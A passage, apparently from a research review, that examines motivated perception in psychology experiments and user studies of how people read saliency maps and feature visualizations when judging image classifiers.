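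In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They showed 138 students lines of various lengths. After each line disappeared, the students were told either to say whether it was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes lines look longer or shorter than they are. The arrowheads shifted both their answers (Cohen's d = 0.67) and the lengths they reproduced (1.29). A second group faced a larger penalty for one kind of wrong answer. This shifted their answers even more (1.08), but it did not shift the lengths they reproduced (−0.12). Telling a third group that one kind of line was more common had much the same effect as the penalty.

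The team then fitted the drift diffusion model to answers from similar experiments. Penalties changed both the drift rate and the starting point, even though they had not changed the reproduced lengths. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues conclude that the model's parameters can't show on their own whether a bias is perceptual. The perceptual reading of the face–scene experiment therefore loses much of the model's support and depends on the scans.

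But the two experiments on payoffs studied a different motive from the one in the bets. When a correct "first" pays ten times as much as a correct "second", a person should say "first" unless they are at least 91% sure that the second dot was faster. Wolf and colleagues write that participants made the most money by answering accurately, which is true for someone who always knows the answer but not for someone in doubt. The students who faced unequal penalties also had good reason to avoid the mistake with the larger penalty. Participants in both experiments could therefore have shifted their answers deliberately, without seeing anything differently.

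In the face–scene experiment, the bonus depended on the image and not on the answer, so leaning towards the welcome answer only lost participants money. This is closer to the position of a reviewer who hopes a model is sound, since calling it sound doesn't make it so. None of the studies described here combined this kind of hope with eye pursuit or line reproduction, so the strongest evidence against motivated perception doesn't test the most relevant case.

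### Where people look

Another explanation for results with blends and ambiguous figures, from Wolf and colleagues, is that people who want to see something look in a different place. In their first experiment, 60 people looked for digits hidden in noise on two discs, one above the other. One disc usually held high digits, which paid more when people detected them. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.63 for the high-value disc and 0.45 for the other, a difference that just missed significance. People's eyes landed on average 0.3 degrees nearer the high-value disc, and those who looked closer to it detected more there and less on the other disc. Once the researchers adjusted for where people looked, the difference in sensitivity disappeared. They found no sign that people attended more to one disc independently of their gaze.

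Two smaller experiments used ambiguous images. In one, 16 people viewed blends of a face and a house, and figures such as the B/13, and pressed a button whenever the image seemed to switch. Differences in their gaze appeared about a third of a second before the press for the blends, but only 67 milliseconds before it for the B/13. Pressing a button takes a few hundred milliseconds, so their eyes may have moved after the switch, particularly with the B/13.

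The other experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled where people looked. Twenty-four people had to look at an assigned spot, and the image vanished after 307 milliseconds or as soon as their eyes strayed. When they looked between the eyes of the face, a face-house blend seemed evenly balanced at 43% face, compared with 49% when they looked at a prominent part of the house. Where they looked also influenced whether they saw a B or a 13. For the seal and donkey, the effect was in the expected direction but not significant.

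So rewards can change where people look, which can change what they see. This is a plausible explanation for the face–scene result, but Wolf and colleagues did not test the whole chain, because participants in the two experiments with ambiguous images had nothing to gain from either reading. The missing test would repeat the bets while holding participants' gaze still, to see whether the bias disappears, as it would if gaze explained it.

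### The wider dispute

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires, emotions or abilities change what people see. They argued that none of these papers gives compelling evidence of such effects, because the same few mistakes could explain the results.

One mistake is failing to test cases where an effect should vanish. An earlier team had found that people who recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but had people rate the room's brightness by choosing a matching gray patch instead of a number. If recalling the act made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect would cancel out. People still chose a darker patch, so the effect could not have been perceptual.

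Participants may also work out what the experimenter expects. In one well-known experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. When another team told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment, the effect disappeared, and only people who had guessed the hypothesis had shown it. With Szymanek's walking figures, however, the people who guessed the purpose showed no effect. It is therefore useful to ask participants what they thought an experiment was about, but guessing correctly does not always make them more likely to show the effect.

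Firestone and Scholl object that Balcetis and Dunning did not measure attention in the B/13 experiments. Attending to a different corner can flip a Necker cube, the line drawing of a cube that seems to point in either of two directions. Attending to different parts of the B/13 could likewise change whether people see a B or a 13. In Firestone and Scholl's view, this only changes the input to vision, much as closing one's eyes does. Wolf and colleagues' later forced-gaze result for the same figure gives the objection some support.

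In one of the replies printed alongside the article, Balcetis and Cole answer the charge that participants simply report whatever earns a reward. They describe an experiment that showed people a letter and a number at once, in a setup where the two images compete for awareness. One kind of image won points and the other lost points. Participants could also gain an unspecified number of points for correctly reporting everything they saw, but they still mostly reported only the rewarded image. They also reported the images that lost points no less often than in a baseline condition, although someone lying to gain points would have left them out. This is a good argument against simple dishonesty, but it doesn't rule out attention as the explanation. And since participants didn't know how many points full reporting would earn, the incentive to be honest may have been weak.

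Beck and Clevenger reject the comparison with closing one's eyes. They note that when people search video clips for humans or for vehicles, the response of the whole visual cortex shifts towards that category. Block also cites an experiment on mental imagery. People saw 12 dots from a five-by-five grid and, up to five seconds later, another 12, and had to find the one position that was empty both times. When they had at least a second and a half to form an image of the first set, they could lay it over the second and did very well. Block accepts that one could keep a boundary between perception and thought by classing such imagery separately.

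Much of this depends on what counts as perception. Firestone and Scholl want to know how the mind is organized, so they care whether a wish affects vision directly or through attention. The distinction matters less for someone reading a heat map, because a reviewer who attends only to the red patch that resembles an ear, or who has had time to imagine a dog in the map, will sincerely believe that it shows a dog.

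### Lack of control

People may also want to find a pattern without caring which one. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who feel they have lost control look for order to compensate. This would be relevant to anyone responsible for a system they don't understand.

In one of their six experiments, some participants did a task with random feedback, so nothing they did affected how well they seemed to be doing. All participants then looked at 24 grainy pictures, 12 with a hidden object and 12 from which the researchers had removed the object. Those given random feedback reported an object in 5.16 of the 12 empty pictures on average, against 3.47 for the others (P = 0.09). Even the lower figure is a false alarm rate of 29%, not far from the rate for faces in random blobs. In another experiment, people who recalled a threatening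 situation they could not control saw images in 2.92 of 10 random dot patterns, against 0.92 for people who recalled a threat they could control. In other experiments, people who lacked control were more superstitious, believed more in conspiracies, and saw false connections in stock market news.

The samples were small, with 36 people in the first of these experiments and 25 in the second. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged this but argued that the consistency of the results made up for it. That consistency is a reason for doubt, because a real effect tested on small groups should produce more varied results, with some very clear and some outright failures. The main comparisons in all six experiments have P values between 0.02 and 0.09, mostly just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

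Larger attempts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and agent detection. They found no overall effect, and their Bayesian analysis favored the absence of one. They also redid a recent meta-analysis and found a fairly small effect and strong signs of publication bias, meaning studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

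*Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reports six online studies, the first of which used the 2008 wording almost exactly. Among its 272 participants, those who recalled a situation they could not control felt less in control, but they endorsed conspiracy ideas slightly less than the others. People who generally felt less in control believed more in conspiracies (r = −0.24 between control and belief). This may be why the theory seems plausible, but a correlation can't show that losing control causes the belief.

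The picture experiments have been tested less. *Lacking control, Pattern Perception, and Symptom Overendorsement* describes a failed attempt to repeat the result with grainy pictures, but the attempt had only 28 participants and could easily have missed a real effect. Another follow-up, *Lacking Control*, reports that people saw more illusory patterns when they lacked control in bad circumstances and fewer when they lacked it in good ones. On balance, the evidence that losing control makes people see patterns is too weak to rely on. The experiments with bets and payoffs are better evidence that motives matter, because the disagreement there is about how a motive changes people's answers, not whether it does.

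### Consequences for people who read explanations

If a motive affects what people see mainly by changing where they look, a fixed viewing procedure could help, such as showing every reviewer the same parts of a heat map for the same length of time. The choice of parts would matter, since forcing people to look between the eyes made them see more of the face. Prescribing a single spot would replace each reviewer's bias with the bias of whoever chose it, so reviewers would have to look at the parts that count against the reading they want as well as the parts that favor it.

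If motives mainly change what people report, paying for accuracy should reduce bias, especially where people had been choosing the answer that paid best. It may do less to reduce bias that comes from hoping for a particular answer. In the face–scene experiment, participants were still biased even though they earned money for every correct answer and their bias lost them money. The bets were worth four times as much as a correct answer, so a larger reward for accuracy might have worked better, but the experiment did not vary that reward.

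If a motive changes perception itself, an honest reviewer with a fixed procedure and good incentives could still see the pattern they hope for. People who don't care about the result, or don't know which result is welcome, would then be safer reviewers. The people who approve AI models often care about the result and know which one is welcome.

Paying for accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. The experimenters knew how much face they had put into each blend. Usually nobody knows whether a classifier relied on the dog, so a developer could reward accurate readings of explanations only on test cases where the answer is known.

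## User studies of saliency maps

User studies give people an explanation of a working classifier and ask them to use the explanation, for example to predict the classifier's next answer or to decide whether a company should sell the classifier. The main studies of saliency maps date from 2020 to 2024. Most of them used image classifiers that are simple compared with current models, so their results are probably better evidence of how people read maps than of how well anyone could explain a current model.

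### How a saliency map is computed

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces a score for each label it knows. A gradient map shows how steeply the score for one label, say "husky", would change if each pixel in turn became slightly brighter. Software ignores the direction of the change and colors the pixels with the steepest slopes red. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give a formula that amounts to this:

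importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

where S is the score for the chosen label and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel.

The slopes can be exactly right and still leave out most of what a reader wants to know. Take two tiny classifiers that look at only three pixels:

first score = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃

second score = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃

Without their signs, the slopes are 2, 2 and 0.1 for both classifiers, so the two maps are identical. But the first classifier responds to the contrast between two pixels, as at an edge, and the second responds to their combined brightness. If both pixels brighten equally, the first classifier's score stays the same and the second's rises. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two classifiers, but in a real network the slopes also change from one image to the next.

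Other methods compute the map differently. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting slopes. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a reference image, such as a blank one, to the real image. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes shares of it back through the network by fixed rules. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of the regions that contributed to a prediction. It was by far the most common method in the 68 user studies that Müller (2024) reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*.

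Like the husky map, all of these show which part of the image mattered, but not what about that part mattered. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an animal's ear, which a classifier might use because it is pointed or because it is narrow.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) identifies further gaps in what saliency maps explain. A map cannot highlight a property of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting. When the classifier fails to find an object, the map has little to highlight, so it doesn't explain what was missing. It also doesn't show how far the score would fall in another photograph if the highlighted part were absent.

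### Predicting what the classifier will do

An easier version of the counterfactual simulatability test uses new images instead of altered ones. Researchers show people explanations for some images, then ask them to predict the model's output on others. Reading too much into a saliency map doesn't improve a person's score unless the interpretation happens to be right.

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognize the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs, some of which the network had gotten right and some wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about, so the maps could help only if participants learned something general about the network from them.

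People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly (8.5 of 14 photographs), compared with 55.1% (7.7 of 14) for people without them (p = 0.045). The two groups were about equally confident.

The network was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. Participants predicted it would be right 67.3% of the time. With maps, they predicted 43.8% of the cases where the network missed an animal and 49.2% of those where it reported one that wasn't there. Together with the averages for all participants, these figures imply that people without maps predicted about 30% and 45%, and that maps made almost no difference on photographs the network got right. So the small benefit seems to have come from making people less sure that the network would succeed. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions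 about individual kinds of outcome, and the network got only eight photographs wrong.

The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Participants listed the features they thought it was sensitive to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% among people who did not. People without maps more often mentioned the background and color. A map may therefore draw attention away from causes it cannot show.

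Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for a larger test, and 723 passed the screening. Participants saw five images at a time with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images without any explanation, and repeated this twice. Alongside the five images, some saw maps made by one of six methods, some saw no maps, and some saw a map of what stands out to a viewer, which does not depend on the classifier. About 30 people took part in each condition of each task.

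Participants had something different to learn in each task. In the first, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would be wrong. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to that of people who saw no maps, so 1.00 means the maps had no benefit.

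| Task | Range across the six kinds of map | Map unrelated to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Foxes | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM maps, people predicted 84.1% of the husky classifier's answers by the last round, compared with 62.9% without maps. This is the best result for saliency maps in any of these experiments. It is convincing because the unrelated map, which works much like a null control, didn't help. If any colorful overlay made people pay closer attention and do better, the unrelated map should have helped too. On the foxes, no kind of map helped.

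The researchers then looked for what predicted which maps were useful. Many developers compare methods by a faithfulness score called Deletion, based on erasing the pixels that a map ranks highest. Deletion did not predict usefulness, and some of the methods that scored best on it were among the least useful to people. This doesn't mean that faithful maps are worse for readers, since the study covered only six methods, and erasing pixels produces odd images that may confuse the classifier for other reasons. But a developer can't assume that a map with a good Deletion score will teach people anything.

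The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Snow and grass look different, so knowing which part of the image the classifier relied on is almost enough to get the answer. The highlighted parts of two foxes look alike, so the reader would also need to know which of their features the classifier was using. This is consistent with saliency maps showing where a classifier looks but not what it uses there, although with only three tasks, some other difference between the fox task and the other two could be responsible.

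### Believing the classifier

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured belief directly in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one kind of task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation for the classifier's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that participants could not check it against the photograph.

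The table covers heat maps from Grad-CAM, which explains an ordinary classifier, and BagNet, a classifier that computes its answer by adding up the evidence in its own map. The last two columns, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

| Maps and photographs | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
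| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

People tended to believe the classifier in every row, and their sensitivity was poor. Kim and colleagues call this tendency confirmation bias and link it to the explanations. However, they had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants may therefore have been inclined to believe the classifier before they saw any maps.

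There is some reason to think that it was. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), people who predicted a classifier's answers without any explanation expected it to be right 73% of the time, which is close to the rates in the table. That expectation would also be sensible outside an experiment, since most classifiers people come across are usually right. The low d′ is more worrying. Wherever the lean came from, the maps gave people little they could use to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

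Experiments with better comparison groups suggest that saliency maps can increase people's tendency to agree with a classifier. Müller lists several in which people with maps agreed with the classifier more often without becoming more accurate. Sayres and colleagues found that maps improved physicians' diagnoses when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose disease in images from healthy patients.

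Kim and colleagues also used a task in which a tendency to say yes could not raise scores. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and tried to pick the correct one. When the classifier was correct, people with Grad-CAM maps picked the correct answer 71.2% of the time for birds and 51.2% for everyday objects, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When the classifier was wrong, they picked the correct answer only 26.4% of the time for birds and 30.0% for everyday objects.

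When people were asked which answer the classifier had chosen on those same wrong bird predictions, they were right 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave people some information about which answer the classifier had chosen, but almost none about whether that answer was correct. A reader who picks the most convincing map will often just be picking the classifier's answer.

Participants still valued the explanations. After learning their scores, they said they would need, on average, 6.2% higher accuracy to switch to a classifier without explanations for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9% higher accuracy for high-risk uses such as driving.

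### Finding faulty models

An overseer's task is closer to a quality tester's, the role Adebayo and colleagues gave 54 people in a 2020 study. Participants looked at photographs of dogs with a classifier's answers and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were sound, and others had known faults. One relied on the background behind the dog, one had been trained on mislabeled images, one had scrambled weights in its top layer, and one was shown breeds it had not been trained on.

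People mostly rejected the last three classifiers, but because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they seldom mentioned the maps. The maps did matter for the classifier that relied on the background. It got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound classifier. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the classifier.

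The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the answers because they knew something about dogs. This matters for oversight, since reviewers often look at explanations because they can't check every answer themselves.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find a false cue that nobody had warned them about. They trained classifiers to rely on a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed this by adding the cue to other images and checking that the classifier's answer changed. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated sound and faulty dog-breed classifiers on a five-point scale. The researchers told only some of them about possible false cues.

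Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two kinds of explanation. TCAV estimates how much a concept the user names, such as stripes, affects an answer. Influence ranking lists the training images that affected the answer most. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
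| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, people who had no warning rated the faulty classifier as highly as the sound one, but with saliency maps they rated it a point lower. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because the faulty classifier's median rating was 3, which is neutral, so at least half of the raters did not rate it negatively. Müller counts it as a benefit because the maps moved ratings in the right direction. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on how the maps are used. A team with other checks could welcome a tool that raises doubts, but if the map is the last check before release, a neutral rating isn't enough to stop a faulty classifier from being released.

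A map can reveal reliance on a tag only if the reader looks at an image that contains the tag, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose one. Even in such an image, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. The same paper compared each map by computer with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For X-rays of hands, gradient maps scored 0.65 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. For dogs, they scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored it.

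A reviewer who sees a bright patch over the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relies on it. The patch may appear because the tag has sharp edges, which Rudin observed that saliency maps tend to highlight. Conversely, no method reliably showed the blurred background, even though the classifier depended on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a milder conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, so it doesn't show whether a person looking at the maps would notice those cues.

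### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang and colleagues propose a theory of how people draw conclusions from a saliency map. Without an explanation, people expect the AI to decide as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and they shift their belief towards the answer whose map is most like the one shown.

For two possible answers, A and B, their formula comes down to a version of Bayes' rule:

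odds of A after looking = odds before × exp[λ × (similarity to own map for A − similarity to own map for B)]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly people react to a difference. Suppose the reviewer of the husky photograph is 70% sure that the classifier will answer "husky" rather than "grass". The saliency map highlights the dog, so it has a similarity of 0.8 to the map the reviewer would draw for "husky" and 0.4 to the one they would draw for "grass". With λ set to 5 for illustration, the reviewer becomes about 95% sure of "husky". If the map highlighted the lawn instead and the two similarities were reversed, the reviewer's confidence in "husky" would fall to 24%.

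Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabeled. One group of 41 people guessed whether the classifier had chosen the true label or a wrong one, and their guesses supplied the starting odds. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label. The researchers combined the starting odds with the marked regions to predict what a final group of 46 people would guess when they also saw the classifier's saliency maps.

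The theory's predictions and participants' answers had a rank correlation of 0.86. Part of that fit must come from the starting odds, since people with and without maps saw the same photographs. A better test is to compare the full theory with a version that ignores the map, and the full theory did significantly better. It also did better than versions that measured similarity pixel by pixel or let belief respond to similarity in a less natural way. The researchers had preregistered these comparisons.

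The theory also explains when maps are useful. When the classifier was wrong, its map often differed from what people would have drawn, and seeing it raised the rate of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points. When the classifier was right, seeing the map lowered that rate by about 3 points, since a classifier can reach the right answer by relying on something odd. Maps reduced prediction accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs.

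The formula does not account for whether the map is faithful. A map that covers the dog shifts the reader towards "husky" by the same amount whether it reflects the classifier's computation or artifacts of the saliency method.

Other evidence supports the idea that readers judge a map by their own expectations. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps said they based their rating of the sound classifier on the map highlighting what they had expected. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* found that people more readily accept a map that spills over the edges of an object than one that covers too little of it. This tolerance is unfortunate because spilling over could mean that the classifier uses the background.

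In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied explanations for text rather than images. They showed 136 people an AI's answers to questions about short passages, with various explanations or none. Some explanations highlighted words that the AI had supposedly relied on, and others highlighted words that people had chosen in an earlier experiment. The two kinds of highlighting overlapped little. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful, although the people who chose those words had no access to the AI's computation.

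The human highlighting did not make participants significantly better at the task. Those who trusted the AI more and liked the explanations more tended to do worse. Pafla and colleagues point out that they had set the AI to be wrong half the time, so distrusting it helped, and the correlation might shrink or reverse with a more accurate system. This caveat does not apply to the participants' preference for human highlighting, which is a clear case of people choosing a plausible explanation over one computed from the model.

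Two findings count against a simple version of the idea. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a map covered the object and how confident people were in the prediction. Müller reports several experiments in which deliberately distorted maps changed people's performance very little. In one, by Chu and colleagues, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. But they were judging the image, which they could do while ignoring the map. Expectations probably matter most when someone uses the map to judge the classifier.

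Comparing a map with one's expectations is a reasonable first step, and it is how participants noticed the classifier that relied on the background. It fails when the map looks right but the classifier processes the highlighted region incorrectly, or when the method would have highlighted that region anyway.

### Where maps help

Müller's review, which covers studies found up to February 2024, gives the most favorable evidence for saliency maps. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had none. Of those 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They don't measure how large the effects were, and the review set no minimum standard of quality for the studies it included. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical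 tests of people's performance.

Whether saliency maps helped depended most on the task. When people had to classify images themselves, maps rarely helped, and the few apparent successes mostly came from weak comparisons, such as with random guessing. Maps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart. They were more useful when people had to judge the classifier, and the most consistent benefit was in detecting bias, as in the husky and wolf task. In interviews, professional developers also described using maps to form and test ideas about what a model relies on.

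Some of the developers interviewed stopped looking after a few examples showed an apparent problem, so they might miss other problems or misjudge how common the first one was. Maps seem to be good for suggesting where to look, and testing those suggestions on more images would guard against both errors.

Detecting a bias is also easier than ruling one out. Müller cites an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues in which maps helped people recognize when a classifier relied on an artifact in its data, but helped less in recognizing when it did not. A reviewer who approves a model is judging that it has no such bias.

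## User studies of feature visualizations and top-activating examples

People use feature visualizations and top-activating examples to decide what one unit of a network, such as a neuron or a filter, detects. "This unit detects dog heads" is a claim about every image the network could receive, but the person making it may have seen only nine. The best user studies test such claims by asking people to predict how a unit will respond to a new image.

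### Making a feature visualization

Most of these studies used a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*. The software starts with random noise and calculates slopes as it would for a gradient map, but for the unit's activation instead of a label's score. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. For most of the images in the article, it repeats both steps 2,560 times.

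Without further constraints, the result is full of noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing to a person. The software therefore searches for the image x that maximizes something like

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty is on differences between neighboring pixels. The software can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger constraint uses a second model that has learned from real photographs and searches only among images that this model can produce.

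These constraints can put things in the picture that the unit does not respond to. Suppose a unit responds to the brightness of one pixel, x₁, and ignores its neighbor, x₂. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two, weighted by λ. The software then maximizes x₁ − λ(x₁ − x₂)², which is highest when both pixels are fully bright, because a darker x₂ would add to the penalty. Someone looking at the result would conclude that the unit detects a bright pair.

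A second model trained on photographs could add a whole object in the same way. If a unit responds to fur, and the photographs only showed fur on animals, the search may produce an animal with a face. The parts that make the picture easy to recognize may then be parts the unit doesn't respond to. Olah and colleagues say that this approach gives the most realistic images but can leave it unclear what came from the network and what from the second model.

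A single image can mislead even without a second model. One of their visualizations had two eyes and a downward curve, and looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then had the software produce several different images. Some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. But requiring the images to differ can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes.

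Synthetic images are supposed to show what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs do. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, the photographs that activate it most will also show the rest of the dog, whereas a synthetic image might show only the eye. If synthetic images are more precise, people should predict a unit's behavior better from them than from photographs.

### Choosing the image that activates the unit

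In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others. The first experiment, with ten people familiar with convolutional networks, also included trials with no references.

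One of the two photographs is always correct, so a tendency to say yes cannot raise the score. Sensitivity (d′) here is √2 × z(proportion correct). The values in the table are approximate because they come from average scores.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 people) | None | near 50% | near 0 |
| First | Synthetic | 82% | 1.3 |
| First | Photographs | 92% | 2.0 |
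| Second (23 people) | Synthetic | 72% | 0.8 |
| Second | Photographs | 91% | 1.9 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, but ordinary photographs, included as a simple baseline, helped more. Photographs also helped more for units that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret. The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 non-experts and found no significant difference. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise.

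Participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. When they answered correctly, they were also "very confident" more often with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. These results show no sign that synthetic images made people overconfident. But participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which would tend to correct overconfidence, and auditors usually get no such feedback after naming a unit.

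The researchers also asked people to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of the photographs, from −100 to +100. Ratings varied widely and averaged around neutral, even though all three units came from the set chosen for being easy. Doing the experiment raised the ratings significantly for only one of the three. On average, people were better at using the images than their ratings would suggest. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and could not say why. Perhaps people matched colors and textures without forming a clear idea of what the unit detected. If so, a good score would not show that they could have described the unit correctly.

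The scores are also close to a best case. The researchers wanted an upper bound on how useful the images could be, so they took the new photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range, where the difference is easiest to see.

Some correct answers may not come from understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a null control on the same kind of task with two later networks. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what it detects, and kept the weakly activating ones. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, both significantly above the 50% expected by chance. They could apparently rule out the photograph that resembled the weak examples. This is a legitimate way to answer, but it doesn't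 require knowing what the unit responds to.

### Predicting what causes the activation

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the supposed advantage of synthetic images more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch over the area that mattered most for the unit's activation and one with the patch over the area that mattered least. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. They couldn't rule out a copy based on the subject of the photograph, since both showed the same scene.

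Researchers recruited five groups of 50 people online. The group that saw no reference images got 60% right, and the group that saw synthetic images got 67%, a rise in d′ from about 0.4 to 0.6. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area, and they got 66% or 67%. The synthetic images therefore had no measurable advantage over any of the simpler aids. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

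People did better than chance without references because some areas of a photograph are more likely to matter to any unit. Always picking the copy where the main object is visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always picking the copy where the patch covers the plainer area. Neither rule uses information about the unit. Of the rules the researchers tried, picking the copy that leaves visible what people are most likely to look at best matched participants' individual answers. When the references were hard to interpret, participants may have relied on what seemed important to them in the photograph, much as readers of saliency maps compare a map with the one they would have drawn.

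The averages hide large differences between units. People did well on one unit whose references all contained a yellow and black pattern, but scored at or slightly above chance on most units. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always isolate the cause precisely. A finer test might show a larger difference between the aids.

Newer methods might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested a more recent one, MACO, on 174 people with a similar patch task. Their accuracy depended significantly on which visualizations, if any, they saw. However, the study used only units in the output layer. Each of these represents a named class, such as a breed of dog, so they are probably easier to recognize than units in the middle of a network.

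*VITAL* (2025) instead tested whether people can recognize something in a synthetic image. It had 58 people judge, among other things, how well an image reflected a given word, though the paper points out that the word already gives away what the image is meant to show. People also described images without being given a word, and the new method came out well ahead there too. But an animal face that came from the constraints would be just as recognizable as one that the unit responds to, so the results are evidence that the images are plausible, but little evidence about whether they are faithful.

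### Whether the network treats the images like photographs

People may also learn little from synthetic images about how the network responds to photographs, because it processes the two differently. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) checked this with output units of GoogLeNet, whose roles are known. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

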